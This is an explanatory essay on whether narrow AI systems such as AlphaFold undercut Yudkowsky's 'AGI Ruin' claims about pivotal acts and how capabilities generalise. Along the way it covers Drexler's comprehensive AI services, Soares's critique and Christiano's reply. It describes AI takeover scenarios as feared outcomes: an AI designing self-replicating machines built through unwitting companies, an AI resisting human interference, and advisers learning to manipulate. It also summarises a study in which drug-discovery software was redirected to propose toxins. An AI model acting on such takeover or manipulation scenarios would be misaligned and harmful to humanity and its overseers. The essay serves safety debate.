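# Narrow AI systems such as AlphaFold as an objection to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin"

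## What do points 7 and 8 of "AGI Ruin" claim, and what does the objection deny?

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. In 43 numbered points, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human mental work, will kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California. According to Transformer's *Book Review* of his later book with Nate Soares, he started out trying to build such an AI himself and turned to its dangers once he saw how hard it might be to control.

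Points 5 to 9 address the common hope that people could build only AIs too limited to hurt anyone and have those AIs do the work that matters. People who hold this hope usually cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of protein molecules, because it does one very hard scientific job and nothing dangerous.

AlphaFold is a narrow system, meaning it was trained for one kind of task and has little ability outside it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from 2026, gives chess programs such as Deep Blue as the prime example because they beat people at chess but cannot apply that ability to any unrelated problem. A general system can do many unrelated kinds of task, including some it was not trained for.

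Narrow systems appeal to people who worry about AI because these systems seem passively safe, which is Yudkowsky's phrase for a system that lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever its aims. The words "whatever its aims" are important to him because, as MIRI's later edition of the list explains, a capable AI could have almost any goal and nobody yet knows how to give it the right one. Almost any goal is also a reason to gather resources and keep people from interfering. A system therefore needs the right aims only if it has the power to do great harm.

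### From the sponge to the nuclear core

The argument starts from competition. In point 4, Yudkowsky says people cannot just decide not to build AGI, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips it runs on, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after one group is able to destroy the world, five more will be. Point 5 therefore says that a careful group cannot solve the problem by building a very weak system, since this does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is also passively safe but does not prevent Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless laboratory, from destroying the world six months later.

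So somebody has to stop the others. In point 6, Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act", meaning one large action, done with AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In MIRI's edition the term is "pivotal use", and the argument is otherwise unchanged. The first group to build AGI has to carry out this act while few others have AGI, a period that Yudkowsky estimated in 2021 at three months to two years.

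Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", using tiny self-replicating machines that an AI would design. He does not propose doing this, because the machines would have to hunt down chips all over a complicated world, which would make the job needlessly hard to do safely. He says he has something more manageable in mind that is just as politically unacceptable. He calls the GPU example a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would take, and he uses it to test other people's plans by asking whether the AI they describe could do something about that big. He thinks an AI that could not do so will not stop the other laboratories, and he doubts that a more capable one would be easy to make safe.

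Point 7 claims that there is no weak pivotal act. Such an act would have to be within reach of an AI weak enough to be passively safe, yet strong enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people cannot already do without AI, or they could do it today.

In 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made two suggestions to Yudkowsky that show how the conditions work together. Ngo thought that AI might help governments monitor every AGI project, or supply arguments strong enough to frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky answered that monitoring strict enough to work was politically unrealistic, and that the AI would contribute little to it anyway. He asked why, if monitoring would work, governments shouldn't start now. He classed the ability to produce arguments that reliably move world leaders as superhuman manipulation,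 about the worst ability one could want in an AI whose aims are uncertain.

In point 7, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot solve the problem unaided because their opponents are other people of about the same ability who do not want to be stopped. Anyone who turns to AI is therefore asking it to work out things that people were nowhere near working out. He concludes that a system that can do that is not weak, so weakness cannot keep it safe.

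The argument about weakness does not cover systems that are safe because they are narrow. AlphaFold also works out things that people could not, yet people don't fear it. A narrow system may be very strong at its one task and helpless at every other. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason why great strength at one task will spread to others.

Point 8 is meant to give that reason. Yudkowsky writes that the methods training most easily finds for the problems we want solved "readily generalize to problems we'd rather the AI not solve". His example is that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method of driving red cars also works on blue cars.

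In point 9, Yudkowsky concludes that the builders of a safe and useful system would have to run something that could kill everybody but has been designed not to. He compares it to a nuclear core, whose design needs constant upkeep to prevent a meltdown. His standard for success is low, since he would settle for an AI that carries out the pivotal task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He objects to narrow systems because they do not accomplish the pivotal task, and he would object even if he thought them perfectly safe.

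### Red cars and blue cars

The car comparison predates the list. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how hard it is to give a powerful AI the aims its builders intend, in a text chat that Soares moderated. Ngo, the more hopeful of the two, suggested that an AI could understand the world far better than people do while having much less of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that people ask for an AI that does X and not Y because they do not see what X and Y have in common, and he made the car comparison in that reply.

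Yudkowsky distinguished a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to from one that lacks the ability. He said that one can try to build the first, but can't expect a system that drives red cars very well to be unable to drive blue ones simply because its training never included any. The two systems would behave identically on the road, but only the one that lacks the ability is passively safe. The other is safe only as long as it keeps refusing, which brings back the problem of its aims. Later the same day, he added that a system that never drives a blue car could still be very close to driving one, if its internal workings ever came to aim at that.

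Yudkowsky expects abilities to come in bundles like this because of how neural networks are trained. The training method, gradient descent, adjusts the numbers inside a network little by little towards better results. A hard task contains many subproblems, and training could in principle produce a separate trick for each. Yudkowsky expects that training will first find a few overlapping patterns that together handle all the subproblems. Patterns that general will also handle problems nobody was training for. He added that this outcome "depends on how hard you optimize" and that many systems trained by gradient descent are nowhere near superhuman.

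Science illustrates better than driving what the shared part might be. When Ngo proposed that an AI might solve scientific problems without being much of an agent, Yudkowsky pointed out that a scientist has to think up experiments. That means searching for actions whose consequences will distinguish one hypothesis from another, which is a form of planning, and planning can be used outside laboratories too. He allowed that an AI that only analysed data others had collected would be less worrying, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that.

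Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded chipping flint and outwitting other people, and the same genes later enabled humans to build nuclear power stations, which selection had never rewarded. Ngo thought human evolution was a poor guide to AI. He argued that genes can pass on so little knowledge that each person has to learn nearly everything afresh, which favours general learning ability, and that our ancestors had to survive in a harsh world full of rivals, which favours seeking power. A network trained on mathematics or science is under neither pressure. Ngo also thought the argument reflected a bias, because people tend to lump different abilities together as long as nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that this bias exists, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any creature that can see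 can also hear.

Given that concession, the car comparison illustrates Yudkowsky's answer but isn't evidence for it. Skill at driving red cars carries over to blue cars because paint has nothing to do with driving. The dispute is over whether designing molecules and deceiving people are as closely related as driving red and blue cars, or as different as seeing and hearing.

### The objection in premises

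Soares stated the objection during the same exchange, as his guess at what Ngo believed. Yudkowsky had argued that only plans whose parts are all tightly coordinated towards one target could change the course of history enough, and that such plans are dangerous whatever produces them. Soares compared these plans to lasers. He guessed Ngo would reply that people had better save the world without lasers, and that recent progress, "from AlphaGo to GPT to AlphaFold", suggests they can. Ngo put the objection in his own terms in a later conversation with Yudkowsky. He granted that AlphaFold does only a small part of the work of inventing a new technology, but expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get more work out of narrow systems, if necessary by training another narrow system to fill a gap left by the last.

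Laid out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Some AI systems do very hard tasks without having dangerous abilities.
2. Tasks of that kind, singly or together, could be enough to remove the danger from AI that others might build.
3. So nobody needs to build a dangerous general system in order to remove it.

Premise 1, that great ability at one task can come without dangerous abilities, opposes point 8. Premise 2, that safe systems can be enough to end the danger, opposes point 7. The conclusion follows only if both premises hold for the same tasks, so somebody must find a task, or a combination of tasks, that narrow systems can do safely and that would end the danger. AlphaFold by itself shows only that narrow systems can safely do something impressive, namely protein prediction.

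Specialists seem to disagree more about the sufficiency premise than about the other one. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports how eight members of the safety team at DeepMind, the laboratory that made AlphaFold, rated every point on Yudkowsky's list in August 2022. Point 8 was among the points they agreed with most, and they were split over points 5, 7 and 9. They objected most to point 6, largely because "pivotal act" suggested to them a sudden move by a few people.

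The team's short label for point 5 was "Narrow AI is insufficient", although Yudkowsky had written there about a very weak system, so they evidently saw the two ideas as close. One member disagreed with the point because narrow AI might help people cooperate. Two more disagreed on principle. They thought researchers should look for ways to remove the danger with fairly narrow systems, though they admitted that this problem was still unsolved. Eight colleagues are a small sample, and the team warned that people often accepted a point as stated but doubted what it implied for the risk. Still, they mostly accepted Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars without feeling bound to give up on narrow AI.

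### How much does point 8 cover?

They could do that consistently, because point 8 has two readings. The universal reading is that any useful ability brings dangerous abilities with it, while the conditional reading makes this claim only about abilities great enough for a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky's wording in 2022 favours the universal reading. He writes of "problems we want an AI to solve" without setting a lower limit on their difficulty, and he says flatly that one cannot build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If that is the claim, it is false. Deep Blue was a counterexample 25 years earlier, since it was useful, superhuman at chess, and dangerous to nobody.

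Yudkowsky's remarks in 2021 suggest otherwise. Ngo observed that existing systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without search abilities general enough even to try taking over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed without reservation. A moment earlier, Yudkowsky had asked whether a system could be able to drive only red cars. He answered "In principle, sure!" but added that the first red-car driver found by training will probably drive blue cars as well. "AGI Ruin" opens with a similar caution, that nothing on its list is supposed to be impossible in principle, only out of reach in the time available and on the first try. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* applies the car comparison at the same high level of capability, arguing that an AGI able to engineer nanotechnology could not keep that ability while losing the ability to deceive and plot.

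The conditional reading is therefore fairer, and a chess program doesn't refute it, since nobody could perform a pivotal act with one. But this reading makes the claim much harder to test, because any harmless system can be dismissed as too weak to count. Ngo asked what distinguishes a human-level chess player from a human-level galaxy coloniser, and Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, though part of it was the ability to learn new domains. The remaining evidence is indirect. If hard tasks require shared patterns, then transfer, or improvement on one task from training on another, should increase as the tasks get harder.

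On the conditional reading, premise 1 and point 8 can both be true, because the very hard tasks that narrow systems do safely may all fall short of a pivotal act. The objection then depends mostly on premise 2. One test of premise 2 is how far AlphaFold's work is from a pivotal act, which addresses the case of a single system. Another is what many limited systems could do in combination. Premise 1 depends on the kind of ability that AI training produces, which people still disagreed about when *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026) revisited the list.

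## What can AlphaFold do, and how far is that from a pivotal act?

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding a protein's shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 they had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions whose amino acid order they knew.

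### From a sequence to a shape

People who mention AlphaFold usually mean AlphaFold 2, which *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. The program starts from the sequence of one protein, searches genetic databases for the sequences of its evolutionary relatives, and lines them all up. The relatives help because if two places far apart on the chain tend to change together from one relative to the next, they probably touch in the folded protein. If biologists already know the shape of a relative, the program can use that too.

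The network then works on two tables. One holds the lined-up sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, and each entry gradually comes to represent the pair's relative position. A block of layers called the Evoformer uses each table to update the other, and the network has 48 such blocks in a row. Many of the updates work on three amino acids at a time, because the distances between three points must form a triangle. The distances from A to B and from B to C therefore limit the distance from A to C.

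Another part of the network builds the shape. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid body, starts them all at the same point, and shifts and turns them until they form a protein. It outputs a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is. The program feeds this output back through the whole network several times. Jumper and colleagues looked at the intermediate shapes and found that an easy protein settled within the first few layers, while a hard one from the virus that causes COVID-19 changed shape repeatedly until nearly the end.

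The training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein shapes that laboratories had found by experiment. Training adjusted the network to bring its predicted atom positions closer to the measured ones. The team then used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions with high confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the experimental shapes.

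In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a contest whose organisers hold back newly found protein shapes so that nobody can look up the answers. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that DeepMind launched, announced IsoDDE, a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the cases least like its training data. In May Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released open models that predict protein shapes and design new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Some of these designs work in laboratory experiments. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the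 AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) reports that the dedicated team no longer exists, which did not surprise John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contests. Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, but he still considers several related problems open. For example, many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers struggle to predict those shapes or what will bind to them.

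AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the coordinates of its atoms. It has no way to model people, make plans or choose experiments. It does search, in a sense, when it rearranges a difficult protein over many layers, but only among arrangements of that one molecule, not among actions in the world. It can flag part of a prediction as doubtful, but a biologist has to decide whether it is worth running an experiment to settle the doubt.

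### Why a narrow system was enough

Protein folding suited a narrow system unusually well. The problem has one kind of question and one kind of answer, and an experiment can check the answer. Decades of laboratory work had produced many solved examples, and genome sequencing had supplied billions of sequences to compare. AlphaFold still depends on those sequences, and its accuracy drops a good deal when it finds fewer than about 30 related to the protein it is predicting. According to Moult, DeepMind picked the problem because both the company and everyone else would be able to tell whether it had succeeded.

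AlphaFold succeeded partly because of the properties of proteins themselves. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* sets out Yudkowsky's explanation that natural proteins fold reliably and that evolution has repeatedly found workable ones. If evolution can find them without foresight, the problem must have enough regularity for machine learning to pick up.

A pivotal act offers almost none of this. There is no database of cases in which someone stopped every other laboratory from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in point 11 of his list. In MIRI's edition, he says that a million training runs of failing to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so a system that has to succeed at such a task must apply what it learned from less expensive and safer tasks. He adds that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people would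 notice.

AlphaFold is harmless and far from a pivotal act for the same reason. Its task had plentiful examples and quick checks, which let it succeed without learning anything else, and the pivotal task lacks both. This doesn't prove that no narrow system could do something pivotal, but it makes AlphaFold a poor example to generalise from.

### A drug designer turned to poisons

Within its own domain, AlphaFold generalises well beyond its training examples. It was trained on pieces of protein at most 384 amino acids long, but it correctly predicted the structure of a protein with 2,180. It also correctly predicts the structure around a zinc atom, although it doesn't predict the zinc itself. These are small, harmless examples of what Yudkowsky means by patterns that generalise.

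A 2022 study by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues is more troubling. They work for a company that uses AI to design drugs, and their software normally predicts toxicity so that it can avoid harmful molecules. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they had it look for toxic molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that in one night the software came up with 40,000 substances, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina remarked on how much the process resembled the company's ordinary work.

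The researchers made none of the molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed out that past weapons programmes repeatedly failed at things that had looked possible in theory. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, gives a roughly accurate summary: the study showed how easily people can redirect such software, but left open how poisonous the molecules are.

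The comparison with red and blue cars fits this case almost perfectly. A model that can recognise poisons well enough to avoid them can also find them, and no amount of training on harmless drugs would have separated the two abilities. But the model gained no abilities outside chemistry. It could not buy ingredients or persuade anyone to mix them, and it had no aim until the researchers gave it one.

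This somewhat weakens the objection's first premise, that AI can do very hard tasks without having dangerous abilities. An AI that is good at designing drugs does have a dangerous ability, which a malicious chemist could use. But Yudkowsky's list is about an AI that does harm in pursuit of its own aims, and a molecule generator has no way to do that. The study supports his account of how abilities spread between closely related tasks, but it gives no reason to think that an AI trained to design molecules would also learn to manipulate people.

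### From a predicted shape to a working machine

Yudkowsky also cites AlphaFold as evidence, but for the opposite purpose. In point 2, he argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could overpower humanity without needing human infrastructure for long. In his example, an AI designs proteins that assemble into microscopic machines, and gets companies and unsuspecting people to make the proteins. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but he remarks that "one hears less of this after the advent of AlphaFold 2".

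Ngo's side cites AlphaFold to show what a system can lack and still do impressive work, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's use of it to show that molecular engineering is easier than sceptics thought. But if Yudkowsky is right about the engineering, it matters how much of the distance to a pivotal act AlphaFold has covered.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, which is a first step towards building a molecular machine. Someone designing such a machine also needs to do the reverse and find a sequence that produces a desired shape, which protein-design models such as Biohub's can now do for some purposes. The designer then needs to predict how the parts behave, including how strongly they bind, how they move, and what they do in the presence of everything else in the mixture. Isomorphic Labs says that knowing structures was not enough even for designing drugs on a computer,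 and a drug is only one molecule. A nanosystem would need many kinds of parts that work together, take instructions and make copies of themselves.

Sceptics of Yudkowsky's scenario argue that nobody could get through these later stages without repeated experiments. An engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time, but only because other engineers have already tested every component thoroughly, and no such stock of components exists for molecular machinery. A designer also can't calculate everything from the laws of physics, because exact calculation is infeasible for systems of that size and the workable approximations need checking against measurements. On this view, even a very intelligent AI would need years of repeated experiments with a good laboratory.

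Yudkowsky answers that the same style of argument would have ruled out AlphaFold. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could handle proteins chosen because they fold predictably. A much weaker program later learned to handle natural proteins in general. A designer can likewise choose convenient parts, and doesn't need to understand all the inconvenient ones.

This is a fair reply to anyone who says prediction is impossible in principle. It is a weaker reply to the claim that experiments are necessary, because AlphaFold was trained on the results of an enormous number of them. IsoDDE's improvement on unfamiliar molecules suggests that models can get more out of such data than AlphaFold 3 did, though how much more is unknown.

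Neither outcome helps the narrow-AI objection much. If building a nanosystem takes years of experiments, someone has to plan them. An AI that plans them is no longer like AlphaFold, and if people plan them, the work goes at roughly the speed of people with a very good instrument. If an AI could skip the experiments by working everything out from existing knowledge, it would need the kind of broad reasoning that made people worry about general systems.

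### Proofs, patterns and experiments

Yudkowsky was more willing than his list suggests to grant that some superhuman abilities could be harmless. In 2021 Ngo asked whether his view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied by imagining aliens who promise a safe superintelligence to anyone who gives them a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He said people could then try to build a "shallow mind" that learned a vast number of proof patterns by practising against itself. It would search very deeply through those patterns without ever understanding mathematics as well as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

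Ngo suggested that people pursue goals because of emotions and rewards that evolution gave them, and that a mind without these would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky answered that a pivotal act that required only pattern recognition, like one that required only mathematics, would "instantly become the prime direction of research".

These concessions have limits. Yudkowsky was talking about a shallow prover, whereas Ngo had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than any human. Yudkowsky also expected skill at proving theorems to generalise eventually to taking over the world, though later than other skills would. And he said that even if a proof could save the world, he wouldn't yet know how to build the prover without killing everybody. Still, AlphaFold is a pattern recogniser, and he had allowed for systems like it before he wrote "AGI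 Ruin".

Yudkowsky would not grant that any of this helps. As he and Ngo went through one limited system after another, he kept asking what people would do with it. He said he could build a very safe rock if anyone could save the world with one. He knew of no pivotal act that needed only proofs or patterns, and the tasks he thought might be enough all looked much more dangerous to him.

Ngo's candidate was scientific research, including research on how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky ranked science as more dangerous than theorem-proving for several reasons. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result, so the AI has to produce work that convinces them. The AI also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it, which a pure theorem-prover need not do. He added that experiments require planning.

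Ngo thought all of this was a matter of degree. An AI might learn to run experiments lasting hours or days but lose the thread after a week, because nobody had trained it to keep going for longer. Yudkowsky said he would use limits like this himself, but he didn't think they would make the problem safe, and he doubted they would hold. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then coped with about 4,000. AlphaFold's step from 384 amino acids to 2,180 is the same kind of overshoot. It is harmless in AlphaFold, but anyone hoping to keep a scientist AI safe by giving it only short projects would be relying on it not to happen.

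### The exemption for biology

The most promising pivotal use of narrow AI may be to make people more intelligent. AI for biology would help researchers find ways to raise human intelligence, and the enhanced people would then work out how to build safe AI or stop others from building unsafe AI. The AI would only do biology, leaving the planning to people. The proposal also avoids the problem Yudkowsky raises, that people face opponents of about their own ability, because enhanced people would be more capable.

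Yudkowsky has considered allowing AI of roughly this kind. His March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He added that if he could write the laws freely, he might allow one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train such systems on text from the internet or "to the level where they start talking or planning". He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated matters. His later book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also calls for a halt to general AI development, with a possible exemption for narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

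The exemption nearly settles which reading of point 8 Yudkowsky holds. If every useful ability brought dangerous ones with it, there could be no safe biology AI to exempt, so he evidently thinks that restricting a system's training data can keep it harmless while it is still useful. The condition about talking and planning suggests that he also thinks this stops working if developers push the training far enough, which is the conditional reading.

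Yudkowsky has not conceded that biology AI could end the danger. His proposal relies on the halt for that, enforced through limits on computing power, tracking of every GPU sold and, if necessary, air strikes on data centres that break the rules. The halt would give biology AI time to work on human enhancement. Without it, enhancement would be far too slow, since he expected the first groups to have a lead of two years at most. Children from enhanced embryos would need about twenty years to grow up and start doing research. A treatment for adults would be quicker, but researchers would still have to discover and test it.

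Drug development gives some idea of the pace. In November 2026, six years after CASP14, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and was still preparing its first drug candidates for clinical trials. Intelligence is probably a harder target than most diseases, because researchers have no dataset on intelligence comparable to the Protein Data Bank and might wait years to learn whether an intervention worked.

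If a halt lasted decades, the delay would matter much less. Yudkowsky wrote in the TIME article that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years between the first ideas about AI and present systems. Enhanced researchers might shorten that. Narrow AI could then help a halt end well, which would be very valuable, but governments would first have to agree to the halt and enforce it.

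They would also have to decide what counts as biology AI. Biohub's protein language model, trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, seems to qualify. Isomorphic's current system is harder to classify, because the company now combines its molecular models with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". If those agents plan their work, they fall outside the exemption, even though they work only on biology.

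## Could many limited systems together do what one cannot?

Isomorphic's mix of molecular models and agents is one example of combining limited systems to get powerful results. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on molecular machines, developed this idea most fully. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that a large collection of "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) could provide everything people want from a superintelligent AI, with no single powerful agent in charge.

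A service does a bounded task with bounded resources and time. Drexler's main example is translation, where text goes in and text comes out. A translator would translate better if it knew a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology. Drexler thinks it could safely have superhuman knowledge of all three, because training would reward it only for using that knowledge to translate, and doing anything else would waste computation.

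So Drexler's services are not limited in the way AlphaFold is. AlphaFold cannot deceive anyone, but a translator with superhuman knowledge of psychology might be able to, and would be safe only because nothing led it to do so. Like Yudkowsky's system that can drive blue cars but refuses to, it would not be passively safe.

Drexler also treats AI research as a service. AI research consists of human tasks, such as devising training methods and designing chips, so if AI gradually automates human tasks, it will gradually automate AI research too. Drexler expects this to look more like an industry, in which some systems develop others as products, than like one system rewriting itself, as earlier writers had mostly imagined. Once trained, a translation system doesn't need the machinery that trained it. The collection as a whole is general, because it can produce a new service whenever someone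 needs one.

Agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, are then optional products. Drexler expected people to want some agents with bounded jobs, but he saw little reason to build a self-improving one with open-ended goals, since services could already do anything useful that it could. He still thought somebody would probably build one unless others prevented it, and he admitted that advanced services would make building one easier.

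### Who chooses the next experiment?

Drexler's example of a hard task is engineering design. One component discusses with the client what to build, another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications, and at the core a loop generates, simulates and scores designs. He points out that human engineers already divide the work like this.

A molecular machine is a harder case because nobody can yet simulate one well enough to skip laboratory experiments. Suppose a team wants a protein that holds two molecules together until they react, and splits the work among four systems. A generator proposes amino acid sequences. A structure predictor like AlphaFold discards those that would fold into the wrong shape. A planner picks the experiments, and a reviewer checks for mistakes and dangers.

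Suppose the generator proposes ten thousand sequences and the predictor passes a hundred. The laboratory makes all hundred proteins, and they hold both molecules as intended, but no reaction follows. Perhaps the molecules face the wrong way, or the protein is too stiff to push them together, or something else in the mixture gets in between. The generator and the predictor can't help, since one proposed all hundred designs and the other passed them. The team needs an experiment whose result depends on which explanation is true, and making another hundred similar proteins would teach it almost nothing.

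A simple rule could make the choice, such as keeping the best design and varying it slightly. That works when each attempt's score shows whether it was an improvement, but here every design scored zero.

People could also make the choice, as Drexler recommends for important decisions. He argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options for people to choose from. People would still make the final choice, but they may not keep control of the decision for long. If the planner understands the chemistry much better than they do, it makes most of the decision when it draws up the options.

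Otherwise the planner chooses the experiments. It must then track several explanations and predict what each experiment would show if each explanation were true, the kind of planning that worried Yudkowsky. But planning over a fixed list of laboratory procedures is much narrower than planning over everything one could do in the world. If the planner can only output instructions to mix, heat and measure, and has learned only from chemistry, it is hard to see how it would turn against anyone.

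The list may not be enough, because the project may need an instrument nobody has thought of, or the whole approach may be wrong. Somebody then has to extend the list or build a better planner, and Drexler gives that job to the services that develop new services. The project still needs general ability, and most of that ability is in those services.

Drexler has a good answer to the worry that planners might learn to talk people into things. Suppose a client follows a piece of advice with probability *p*, and the outcome is worth *V* if they follow it and *W* if they don't. Training an adviser for good results overall means rewarding it for *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*. When *V* is larger than *W*, the adviser can raise this total either by giving better advice or by becoming more persuasive. Drexler would reward it for *V* alone, which doesn't depend on *p*, so becoming more persuasive wouldn't raise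 its reward. But someone still has to estimate *V*, and an adviser could raise its reward by making bad advice look good to that person. Drexler also expects commercial competition to favour manipulative advisers, as it already favours news that spreads whether or not it is true.

### Soares's dilemma

Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), doubts that splitting up the work can succeed. He argues against an "imaginary Eric", and warns that his imaginary versions of people may misrepresent the real ones. Imaginary Eric proposes separate services that each help with part of a large problem, none of them an adversary with goals about the future. Soares expects that either the services will miss "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole problem of alignment,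 that is, of giving an AI the aims its builders intend.

The molecular project shows why this objection is serious. If the planner is restricted to its list, the project stalls whenever the list runs out. A system that can invent new methods and build new planners can keep the project going, but it has roughly the abilities Soares is worried about.

The real Drexler would probably dispute the second half of the dilemma. He argues that a service can apply any amount of intelligence to a bounded task. He also argues that systems with different training and jobs can check one another's work, because secret cooperation among them would be fragile. On his view, a very intelligent service is dangerous only if it also has aims beyond its task.

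Soares thinks limits set in training are unlikely to hold. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to gain much of its ability outside training, just as people get much of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Its abilities would then grow quickly, and nothing would keep its aims as training had set them.

Drexler also suggested a way to get general learning ability without a dangerous system, which was to use AI to produce "learning kernels", compact programs that contain almost no knowledge but can learn almost anything from data. Many systems would compete to write the shortest program that could still learn a wide range of test tasks, from translation to spacecraft design. The competition should remove facts about the world, because they take up space and later training can supply them where a task needs them. The resulting kernel would have Soares's heart of intelligence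 but no knowledge of people or how to deceive them.

AI development has gone in nearly the opposite direction. Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-2. It overlooked what are now called foundation models, large networks that developers train once on an enormous range of data and then adapt to many jobs. These models gained the ability to take on new tasks together with broad knowledge of the world, including people.

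Drexler revisited his report after GPT-4 appeared. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he acknowledged that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thinks his framework still fits, because developers adapt these models to particular jobs with further training and instructions, and a general model is easier to adapt. But he conceded that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that somebody will probably build them. He also worried that a model able to imitate all kinds of people could readily act as a dangerous agent.

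This makes his proposal much less useful to someone defending narrow AI. A team could now run the molecular project on four copies of one language model, each with different instructions. Each copy would do one job but have the abilities needed for all four and many others. The reviewer would also tend to miss the same things as the planner. Using models from different developers might fix that, but it would not make any of the four systems narrow.

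### Which systems come first?

Soares gives a second reply later in the same essay, answering a question from Rob Bensinger about another of Drexler's ideas, a shared language for separate AI components. Soares took Drexler to be hoping that people with narrow AIs could end the danger before anyone built an AGI. He answered that systems without such restrictions would rapidly become more capable and end the world first. This objection applies even if every service is perfectly safe.

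In 2019 Drexler expected the opposite order, with superhuman AI services arriving before the first dangerous agent. He thought that anyone able to build a self-improving agent could more easily use the same techniques to build services. The world could then use those services to prepare for dangerous agents, so he thought nobody needs a risky AI to protect against risky AI.

He sketched the preparation in four steps:

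1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defences, in simulations that give the attackers every benefit of the doubt but give the defenders far greater resources.
2. People deploy the defences that win by a wide margin.
3. They monitor the physical resources of anyone who might attack.
4. They intervene early when those resources become threatening.

A superintelligent agent that appeared in such a world would have no special power, because everyone else would have superintelligent help too. Drexler stresses that this plan does not require anyone to align a general agent first.

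In effect, Drexler replaces the pivotal act with a gradual build-up of defences. But his plan includes worldwide monitoring and enforcement, which Yudkowsky had told Ngo was politically unrealistic. Drexler leaves open how powerful states would agree to it. The plan also needs a period in which services are superhuman and nobody has yet built a dangerous agent. If general agents are easier to build than Drexler once thought, that period may be short or may never come.

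Soares doesn't argue for his view of the timing in that essay, so his second reply is mostly a forecast. Still, Drexler's own later remarks make that forecast more plausible than it would have seemed in 2019.

### Does any one act have to be pivotal?

Paul Christiano, who leads research on alignment, thinks the whole search for a pivotal act is a mistake. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a long response published the same month as "AGI Ruin", he agrees that AI has a good chance of taking control from humanity, perhaps abruptly, and that no existing alignment plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. He also lists disagreements, which he says he mostly states without argument, and several of them bear on limited systems.

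Christiano argues that AI can greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive act. Aligned AI could advance alignment research and convincingly demonstrate the risks. It could also use up what he calls "free energy", meaning the opportunities a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AI has already fixed most of the flaws in the world's software, a hostile AI that arrives later can't use them to break in.

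Christiano also objects to the acts Yudkowsky has in mind. A laboratory that could restrict the world's computers by force could also dictate a new world order, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks ordinary political influence is a long shot, but more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival would suggest.

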